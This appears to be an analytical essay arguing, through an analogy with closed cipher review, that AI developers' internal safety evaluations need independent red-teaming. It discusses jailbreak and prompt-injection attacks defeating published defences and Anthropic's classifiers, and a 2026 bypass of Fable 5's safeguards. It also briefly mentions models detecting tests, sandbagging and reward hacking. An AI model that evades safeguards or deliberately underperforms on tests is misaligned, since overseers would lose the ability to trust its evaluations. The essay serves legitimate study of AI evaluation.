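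*Security by Obscurity*, a reply on Princeton University's CITP blog, argues that Swire slightly missed the point. Cryptographers also keep secrets, but they choose them carefully. They can calculate how much work it takes to guess a random key, but nobody can calculate how hard it is to guess a design. A navy has fewer options because it cannot use encryption to protect a troopship, so it must keep the ship's route secret.

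### Estimating what both teams missed

The value of finding one more flaw depends on how many remain. Eric Rescorla argued in 2004 that software has so many flaws that an attacker will seldom find the same one as a friendly researcher. Publishing and fixing a flaw might then do more harm than good, because it alerts attackers before everyone has installed the fix. But Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* examined reports on Microsoft products and found that different people often discovered the same flaw within a fairly short time.

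Such overlaps can also help estimate how many flaws nobody has found. Biologists use a similar method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of frogs in a pond. They catch some frogs, mark them, let them go and later catch a second batch. If few of the second batch have marks, the pond probably contains many more frogs than they caught. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed using this method for security flaws.

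Suppose an inside team finds 40 flaws in a system, an outside team finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The insiders found 12 of the outsiders' 30 flaws, or 40%. If the outsiders' list is a fair sample, the insiders found about 40% of all the flaws. Their 40 flaws are then 40% of the total, which must be about 100:

N = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Between them the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain. The answer depends heavily on the overlap:

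| Flaws on both lists | Estimated total | Different flaws found | Estimated flaws remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 400 | 67 | 333 |
| 12 | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| 25 | 48 | 45 | 3 |

If the overlap is 3, the outsiders' results suggest that many flaws remain undiscovered, even though the two teams have together found more than in the other cases. If the overlap is 25, the teams have probably found nearly all the flaws, provided the assumptions hold.

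Small overlaps give very rough estimates. If the teams had shared two flaws instead of three, the estimated total would be 600 instead of 400. Geer recommends a corrected formula, which adds one to each team's count and to the overlap, and subtracts one from the result. With three shared flaws, it gives about 317.

A more serious problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 200 flaws, and 20 are so obvious that both teams find them all. The insiders also find 20 of the 180 hard flaws, and the outsiders find 10. If the teams search independently, probably only about one hard flaw will be on both lists. The lists still contain 40 and 30 flaws, but the overlap is now 21, so the formula gives a total of 57. The teams have found 49 different flaws, so they conclude that about 8 remain, when the real number is 151.

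The estimated number of flaws is too low because the obvious flaws make each team look more thorough than it is. The insiders found 70% of the flaws the outsiders found, but only 11% of the hard ones. Two teams with the same training and tools may produce a low estimate even for a badly flawed system.

Studies of real software inspections found the same bias. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared estimates with the actual number of defects and found that the models tended to underestimate, most of all with fewer than four inspectors. One remedy, which Geer takes from a 1993 paper by Vander Wiel and Votta, is to group flaws by difficulty and estimate each group separately. In the example above, this gives 20 easy flaws and about 200 hard ones, which is much closer to the truth. But the estimate for hard flaws is based on a single shared flaw, and in practice people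 would have to judge which flaws were hard.

The estimate can also be too high. If the insiders test only the cipher and the outsiders test only the system around it, their lists may have nothing in common, however few flaws there are. The same can happen if the owner tells the outsiders what it has already found, or pays only for new discoveries. With only two lists, it is impossible to tell whether a small overlap means that many flaws remain or that the teams looked in different places, as they would if they had different assumptions. A review of disease records, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, explains that checking whether two sources are independent requires at least a third. Geer likewise suggests hiring three or more teams to attack the same system independently.

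Even an accurate count of flaws doesn't measure the danger, since one flaw on a sign-in screen may affect more people than ten in an obscure menu. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) instead estimate the chance that the next user meets an unknown flaw. They divide the number of flaws that users reported exactly once by the total number of reports. If 200 reports include six flaws that appear only once, the estimate is 3%. The estimate is too high on average, but in one simulation with 25 reports, it was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of trials.

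This works for ordinary users, who run into flaws by accident. Attackers search for rare flaws on purpose and can reuse any they find, so a flaw that almost no user would encounter may still matter most.

### When nobody looks

Opening a system does not guarantee that anyone will examine it. Anderson accepts this objection and says that how far we can trust a component depends on the scrutiny it actually gets, rather than what it might get in theory. Some manuals for the banks' PIN processors were available online for years before outsiders took an interest. Schneier thought most ciphers that survive a first review are never looked at again, unless they are used in something prominent such as a mobile phone network or an Internet standard.

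Even popular open software can keep its flaws for years. OpenBSD is an operating system known for its emphasis on security, and anyone can read its code. Llansó and McNeil's *Estimating Software Vulnerability Counts in the Context of Cyber Risk Assessments* cites a study of 15 versions of OpenBSD over seven and a half years. Of the vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% were already in the first version studied.

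In Park and Park's model, an open system may go unexamined if it attracts too little attention. If many hackers decide independently whether to examine a system, and on average n of them do, the chance that nobody looks is about e^(−n). That chance is less than 1% when the average is five, 37% when it is one, and 61% when it is one half. An obscure open design could easily attract as little attention as the last case.

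The objection shows that publishing a design isn't enough, but it doesn't make closed review any better. A closed design gets only the scrutiny its owner arranges, plus whatever attackers do in secret, while an open one can get the same inside review and may get outside help as well. But the owner of an open design may count on that help and cut its own testing. Anderson cites work by the economist Hal Varian showing that when security depends on everyone's combined effort, each person tends to do too little.

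An owner can also give outsiders a reason to look for flaws, as NIST did with the AES competition. Each team had a motive to break its rivals' ciphers and didn't have to share those rivals' assumptions.

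## The argument from ciphers to AI models, premise by premise

Wagner, Schneier and Kelsey drew a lesson from CMEA about ciphers. Extending it to AI models takes an argument with four premises:

1. Closed review let a serious flaw through in CMEA.
2. It did so because it was closed.
3. AI developers' internal evaluations are closed in the same respects.
4. Serious weaknesses in AI models are of a kind that attack exposes.

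The conclusion is that we cannot trust internal evaluation to find those weaknesses unless independent red-teamers have also looked for them. The less fully any premise holds, the weaker this conclusion is.

### The premises about CMEA

The first premise seems safe, although one objection is that the review did not fail, because export rules pushed the committee towards a weak cipher and it got one. But CMEA was weaker than those rules required, and so was ORYX, the data cipher in the same standard. Even if the committee was aiming only for moderate security, it ended up far below that, so it missed something. Rose did find the flaw from inside the industry, but apparently years after the committee adopted the cipher, and he could not warn the people who were buying phones.

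The second premise is harder to defend. Phones had little memory, the designers reused a table made for another algorithm, and the government discouraged strong ciphers. These facts explain the flaw fairly well even if secrecy played no part.

However, they mainly explain how the flaw got into the cipher, and the premise is about why it stayed there. A shortage of memory is a reason to reuse the CaveTable, but not to overlook its missing values. The speed of the 1997 break suggests that an open review would have caught them, although the outsiders who broke the cipher had help from Rose's tip.

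A better objection is that a closed review was not enough by itself to cause the failure, since Skipjack's review was also closed and Skipjack has held up. On this view, CMEA's flaw survived because its review was both closed and weak. Opening the review could have made up for the weakness, but so could hiring experienced codebreakers.

Leading AI developers probably have far more relevant expertise than the phone committee did. It is less clear that they are as well prepared as the NSA, which had decades of practice at breaking ciphers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes the science of AI evaluation as "still emerging". An outsider would need to know who tested a developer's model, what they could see and how long they had in order to judge where that developer falls between the committee and the NSA.

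### How closed the developers' evaluations are

CMEA's owners kept the design and the review findings secret, chose the reviewers, and were free to ignore criticism. Each of these is also true of AI developers to some extent.

AI developers keep much of a model's design secret. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, outside reviewers may not reveal its architecture, cost or size. But anyone can send requests to a released model, so secrecy about the tests may matter more than secrecy about the design.

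Reed and colleagues studied what developers disclose about their tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge. They compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, with a checklist of what readers need to know. These were among the most detailed reports of the time. Of the 23 items that applied, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at least partly met by at least one, and the remaining seven were met by none. No report fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated what results would have shown its conclusions to be wrong. Without such a statement, outsiders have no agreed way to refute an evaluation, whereas Wagner and colleagues could refute the claim that CMEA had the security of a 64-bit key.

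Details of method can change what a result means. OpenAI gave o3 the single-answer version of a multiple-choice test on fixing problems in virology experiments. The model scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI was not careless, because it released its report before SecureBio published its recommendation to use the harder version. Because OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, Reed and colleagues could work out why the results differed.

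Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Later reports may have filled some of these gaps, but the example shows that a reader can have all of a model's scores and still lack the comparison needed to judge the risk.

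The developers also largely decide whether outsiders test a model. Anthropic promises evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, if the company decides that a release warrants deeper testing, it works with third parties "when available and feasible". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, commits the company to even less, saying only that it "may solicit" input from outside experts. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* provides for outside involvement "where required or appropriate".

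Legal requirements aside, an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken any of these promises, because the company judges what is appropriate or feasible. The wording of the promises may also change. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in the summer of 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

Anthropic is more specific about its Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months to explain the overall danger from its models. It must get a full external review if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also request a review at any time. Anthropic picks the reviewers, but the trust must approve them. Reviewers cannot have a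 financial interest in the company, and their organisation's success should not depend entirely on working with AI developers. The Skipjack panel would have had difficulty meeting rules like these, because one member's employer stood to profit from the Clipper chip.

Evaluation reports rarely tell readers how the evaluators were selected and paid. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by third parties, and gave each one 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it covered each of several subjects. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for their access and resources, and 0.15 for how they were selected and paid. Seventeen of the 20 reports gave no information on selection and pay. These scores measure reporting, so a low score means that readers lack the information to judge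 the evaluation, not that the evaluation was bad.

Developers publish many of their findings, but they control some of what outsiders can publish. Anthropic may remove material from the public version of a Risk Report for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, though it promises to note each removal. External reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

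OpenAI has begun a pilot of embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside a developer with some of an employee's access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four participating organisations, including Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask for cuts to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

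Under terms like these, Rose could at least have told the public that something was missing. But critics think the assessors will see too little. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of them can read the company's internal messages and that they can talk freely only to pre-approved staff (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

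Finally, developers usually decide what to do about a finding, and outside evaluators can in most cases only advise. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then tell the board and the trust. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with other companies' models, the board and the trust must approve the report. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Developers do act on criticism. In its account of external testing, OpenAI says that assessors found gaps in its methods and evidence and that it then addressed them.

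The third premise is therefore partly true. Models that a company uses only internally resemble CMEA most closely, because outsiders have no access to them and so cannot attack them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) found that most third-party evaluations have tested models through an external interface, which reveals little about how a developer uses and controls its models internally.

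### What attack can expose

The fourth premise is most convincing for safeguards. A developer cannot prove that no jailbreak exists, just as a cipher's designers cannot prove that there is no shortcut for breaking it, and outsiders have broken AI safeguards that passed their developers' tests. The premise also applies to capability tests, where more effort can reveal more ability.

Attacking a model is less useful for finding out how it tends to behave when nobody is provoking it. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI examines whether models try to subvert their own safety training or the controls on them. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will use a form of attack when it checks whether tests can bring out such behaviour. It will also examine whether training rewards subversion and whether any has happened while OpenAI's staff were using the models. Those last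 two questions require training records and logs that the developer holds, and questioning the model from outside cannot replace them.

A defender of the argument could reply that outsiders can study records too, if the developer lets them in. That is right, but independent red-teaming through a public interface would not be enough for this kind of weakness. Reviewers would need access that only the developer can give.

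### Differences between ciphers and AI models

Even where attack does expose AI weaknesses, a cipher differs from a model in several ways that affect the argument.

**No exact security claim.** OpenAI defines severe harm with numbers, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, but it decides whether a model has reached a risk threshold partly by "holistic judgment". Outsiders who attack a model can therefore rarely prove a failure as conclusively as they can with a cipher. But a judgement depends more than a calculation does on who makes it, which is a reason to want a second opinion from someone with no stake in the release. Developers can also allow for uncertainty, as OpenAI says it has done by treating models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out.

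CMEA was a standard for more than four years before its design leaked and outsiders could study it. Anyone can start attacking a new AI model on the day of its release without knowing how it works, so keeping the design secret is less likely to leave a flaw in a released model undiscovered for years. This difference favours the developers. But people who want to misuse the model can start on the same day, which strengthens the case for letting friendly outsiders attack it first.

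**Frequent changes.** Confidence in a cipher can grow for decades, as it has with AES, but much of the confidence in an AI model has to be rebuilt when a new one replaces it. Anthropic asks external reviewers to comment on a Risk Report within 30 days, and it doesn't publish a new report with every model. OpenAI checks every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but doesn't consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A slow outside review may be out of date by the time it appears, and the developer's own tests may be the only ones fast enough to keep up.

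Frequent changes also make repairs easier. Fixing CMEA meant changing the software in phones people already owned, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers can change a safeguard centrally. A missed flaw may therefore do less damage, though a repair can't undo dangerous help the model has already given. Both points are reasons not to treat AI evaluation just like cipher review.

**Models that recognise tests.** Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI lists sandbagging, which includes deliberate underperformance in an evaluation, as a subject for research. It proposes finding a testing method that overcomes the problem, or else assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's real ability. This possibility weakens trust in outside results as well as internal ones, because both teams would miss the same things if a model recognised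 both sets of tests.

**Danger from publication.** Someone who read the CMEA paper still had to write the code and intercept the right messages, whereas anyone with an account may be able to use a published jailbreak at once. That danger is a good reason to delay publishing the details, but not to keep outside attackers away. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. The delay also needs a limit, because a developer may waste it, as did the vendor that Anderson warned.

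Together, these differences weaken the case for reviewing AI models the way cryptographers review ciphers. They are a weaker objection to having a model tested by people who might notice different things.

### How much a clean result should reassure us

Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw. The developer's internal test catches 60% of such flaws and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 models like this, 50 have a flaw, and the test catches 30 of them. The other 20 pass, along with the 50 sound models. The chance that a model with a clean result has a flaw is therefore

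20 / (20 + 50) ≈ 29%

Suppose an outside team runs a second test that is just as powerful. If the two tests are independent, the second catches 60% of the 20 flawed models that the first missed, or 12. That leaves eight flawed models among the 58 that passed both tests, or 14%. But if the second test misses the same flawed models as the first, the chance that a model that passed both is flawed is still 29%.

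The second test's value depends on how many of the missed flaws it catches, rather than how many flaws it catches overall. Suppose the outsiders catch only 30% of all flaws, but also 30% of those the developer missed. They would catch six of the 20 flawed models that the developer passed, leaving 14 flawed models out of 64, or 22%. A second test that caught 60% of all flaws but missed the same ones as the developer would leave more flawed models in use.

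The result also depends on how likely a flaw was to begin with:

| Chance of a flaw before testing | After a clean internal test | After a clean independent test as well | If the second test has the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| 50% | 29% | 14% | 29% |
| 90% | 78% | 59% | 78% |

If flaws are rare, an internal test alone may be enough for many purposes, though a 4% chance of a flaw is still high if the flaw could cause a catastrophe. If nearly every model has a serious flaw, a model with two clean results is still more likely than not to have one.

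All of these inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The power of the internal test is perhaps the easiest to investigate. Transluce, another of the organisations in OpenAI's pilot, has agreed to spend six weeks studying how well the company's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended), according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Such a review could give outsiders a better idea of how much a clean result means.

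The calculation also leaves out that developers fix the flaws they find and test again. If they properly repair the 30 models that failed, all 100 eventually pass and only 20 have a flaw, so the risk falls to 20%. But if the repairs only stop the test from detecting the flaws, all 100 pass and 50 are still flawed, so passing gives no evidence that a model is safe. Schneier's client, who repeatedly patched his cipher, may have ended up near this second case.

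### Worthless evidence or limited evidence

The conclusion that we can't trust internal evaluation could mean that internal results are worthless until outsiders confirm them. A weaker reading is that they are real but limited evidence until outsiders have attacked the model.

The premises don't support the strong reading. In the main example, the internal test cut the chance of a flaw from 50% to 29%, a larger drop than the further one from the independent test. Internal results would be worthless only if the tests caught almost nothing, if repairs merely hid the flaws, or if developers reported clean results whatever they found. Bad news from a developer is also more credible than good news, because a company has little reason to invent a danger in its own product. So when Anthropic raises its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour, the new estimate is useful evidence even if no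 outsider has confirmed it.

The weak reading holds up much better because it requires only that internal tests miss some serious flaws and that outsiders would catch some of those. It can be true even if AI developers are more careful than the phone committee was and some closed reviews succeed. One embedded assessment has already met both conditions. Charnock and colleagues report that a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

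In this arithmetic, outsiders have no inherent advantage. The final figures would be the same if the outside test came first, and a second internal team with different blind spots would help just as much. Anthropic seems to have something similar in mind, since one of its goals is for its own red-teamers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Even a team that good could miss jailbreaks that outsiders would find, and Anthropic can tell whether it has reached the goal only if outsiders keep attacking.

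## AI safeguards that passed their makers' tests and failed outside attack

Researchers who invent a defence for an AI system usually test it themselves before publishing it. Others have often attacked these defences afterwards and found them much weaker than the tests suggested. David Wagner, one of the three cryptographers who broke CMEA, co-wrote two of the early studies that attacked such defences. Outsiders have since attacked the safeguards of commercial models, with more mixed results.

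### Published defences

The early work was about programs that recognise images. An attacker can make such a program misidentify a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting pictures altered in this way and defeated all ten.

A year later Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. They found that seven blocked the standard attacks without removing the underlying weakness. They broke six of those seven completely and the seventh partly, but did not break the other two defences.

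By 2020 researchers knew they should test a defence with adaptive attacks, which are designed with that defence in mind. Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues then circumvented thirteen more defences whose inventors had tried to test them this way. Knowing the right way to test was apparently not enough, as one would expect from Schneier's remark about people who cannot break their own ciphers.

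These counts have some of the same biases as the record of broken ciphers. Tramèr and his colleagues chose their thirteen defences as teaching examples, so breaking all thirteen does not show how often defences fail in general. The 2018 study is better evidence because it covered the defences of one kind from a single conference rather than selecting weak ones. Carlini also worked on all three studies, much as Wagner helped break several phone ciphers.

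The inventors had published their designs, so secrecy cannot explain these failures. They had relied on their own tests, which missed the weaknesses. These cases therefore support having outsiders attack a system, whether or not its design is secret.

The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve newer defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injections, in which a third party plants text that makes a model act against its user's wishes. Most of the defences' makers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

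Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to keep a model focused on what its user asked for. As few as 1% of a standard set of attacks got past them, but an automated adaptive attack got past both more than 95% of the time. In a competition the team ran, over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. A third defence, RPO, adds an optimised instruction to the model's input to prevent jailbreaks. Two automated attacks succeeded against it 96% and 98% of the time.

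Nasr and colleagues blame these failures on how people test defences. Many inventors replay a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models, and others run a general attack program with little computing power and don't adapt it to the defence. The evaluators of the phone cipher A5/2 also relied partly on a fixed set of tests. A good result on a fixed list shows only that the defence stops those attacks, which its designers may have known about while building it.

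The study is an imperfect guide to commercial systems. It gave the attackers a great deal of computing power and, citing Kerckhoffs, assumed that they knew the design. It aimed to find out whether each defence could be beaten, so its success rates are a poor measure of how much work that takes. The team also attacked each defence on its own, whereas a developer can combine several and watch for suspicious users.

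Several of the attackers worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but they had not designed the defences they broke. That seems to have made them independent enough, as it did Rose with CMEA.

### Anthropic's classifiers and ChatGPT Agent

Anthropic ran two large tests of its classifiers around the start of 2025. In the first, it invited people to attack a prototype that guarded one of its Claude models. Over about two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that worked on all ten.

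The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version. In the company's automated tests, the new classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025 Anthropic put a version online for a week and let anyone attack it. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight levels of the challenge. One of the four used a universal jailbreak, and another used a nearly universal one.

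The invited testers and the public attacked different versions, and the public's version was less strict by design. The public challenge also had eight questions instead of ten. The results therefore don't show that the public found what the invited testers had missed.

Chance could explain the difference as well. One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is a rate of about 0.81 in 3,000 hours. If the prototype had been exactly as easy to break, the chance that the invited testers would find nothing in 3,000 hours was

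e^(−0.81) ≈ 44%

Counting the nearly universal jailbreak as well doubles the rate and lowers the chance to about 20%. The first test was therefore too short to distinguish an unbreakable system from one that somebody would break after another few thousand hours. The public demonstration does show that the newer version had a weakness that Anthropic had not fixed after its automated tests.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, found two previously unknown security flaws in it. An attacker could have used them to control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business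 day of the report.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI cooperated and gave the institute access the public doesn't have, including to prototypes of the safeguards, so this was a third-party evaluation rather than an outside attack. It suggests that a developer can get some of the benefit of an outside attack by inviting capable outsiders to test its safeguards and helping them do it.

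### What testers found before the release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was very good at hacking. In tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Fable 5's classifiers were supposed to prevent the public from using that ability by sending risky requests to Opus 4.8.

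Fable's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task in Anthropic's tests when nobody tried to evade the safeguards, according to SC Media's *'Mythos-level' Fable model released to public*. Anthropic also describes several attempts to get past them in the model's system card.

| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | Completed 5% of the tasks, against 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 |
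| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, then for some steps of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | At least ten days | Exploited a Firefox flaw and completed simpler tasks, but found no universal jailbreak |
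| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No success at creating ransomware |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

Anthropic concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The large drop in its own automated test and the failure of so many attempts in the public bounty support this conclusion. But the bounty participants could not automate their attacks through the usual programming interface or go back a step after the system blocked them. Anthropic acknowledges both limits, and also acknowledges that the safeguards on Opus 4.8 were similar but not identical to Fable's.

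The private bounty, the only one in which people attacked Fable 5 itself, is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. At a rate of two jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts, its 2,000 attempts would produce 0.04 jailbreaks on average, so finding none was the likely result. Even at ten times that rate, the testers would have had about a 67% chance of finding none. The private testers may have been more skilled than the public ones, in which case their failure is somewhat stronger evidence.

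The UK institute made the most progress. Within a few hours, its testers got Fable 5 to answer questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it through several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to finish long ones. The institute called these interim results from a short test and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models by how long the attack took. It was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

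Outsiders had found a partial failure before the release, and Anthropic published the finding and went ahead. The company expected its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfect. If this expectation was meant to cover partial jailbreaks as well as universal ones, the institute had already disproved it.

### The Amazon report and the export-control order

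Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was among the first companies to get access to Mythos. Shortly after Fable 5 was released, Amazon researchers testing it found a way past some of its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials suggested that he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

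On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by ten that evening it had switched off both models for everyone.

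Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026) calls the result "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

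The company had trained another classifier in the meantime. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless coding requests. This is good evidence that Anthropic repaired this weakness, but weaker evidence that the classifier would stop a modified attack, because Nasr and colleagues broke defences whose inventors had also stopped the attacks they knew about.

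### How serious the bypass was

Government officials described the problem as very serious, and a senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had shown "recklessness" in responding to it. The Fox Business article *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If so, Fable 5's safeguards had failed at their main purpose.

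David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the jailbreak (Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that officials believed Amazon's findings gave them "proof" and that Amodei's arguments did not persuade them.

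The official explanation later broadened. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary for export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm Jassy's role and said no review by other agencies had been necessary. None of the officials quoted in these accounts gave an example of something dangerous that Fable 5 had done and weaker models could not.

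The order is poor evidence of how dangerous the bypass was. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government did not publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Officials had other worries. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, and that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean company that officials suspected of links to China. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

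Anthropic thought the bypass was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, it argued that the demonstration had revealed only a few simple, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. It warned that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if regulators applied the same standard to everyone.

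Many independent security experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's findings that Anthropic had given her and wrote, "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, *'It's not a jailbreak'*, 2026). She thought Fable 5 had done the kind of work people need when defending software against attack. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision.

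The signatories argued that other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, could reproduce the reported results (CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). They also doubted that Mythos-class models were uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, which is harder to accept given how much better Mythos 5 had done than Opus 4.8 in the Firefox tests. But the first claim is the one that matters for judging the bypass, and anyone with the report could check it by running the other models.

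The experts had a stake in the matter, since many of them use these models at work and the order had taken one away. Moussouris also got the report from Anthropic. Even so, hers is the most informative outside opinion, because she had read the evidence and gave a specific reason for her view. The bypass probably gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere, unless the other companies that Fox Business mentioned found something much worse.

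The safeguards still did not work as intended, because Amazon's researchers got some requests past classifiers that were supposed to block them. The government treated this failure as proof of danger, while Anthropic considered it minor because it posed no danger.

### Checking Anthropic's statements

Anthropic's main factual claim, that other models could match what Fable 5 had done, held up as the company added detail. On 12 June it named GPT-5.5 as one such model. By 30 June it had tested many less capable models and reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. These were the company's own tests, but the results agree with what the outside experts said.

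Anthropic's first statement, however, mentioned only that Fable 5 had identified vulnerabilities. On 30 June the company added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit one. The omission probably didn't hide a serious danger, because every model Anthropic tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

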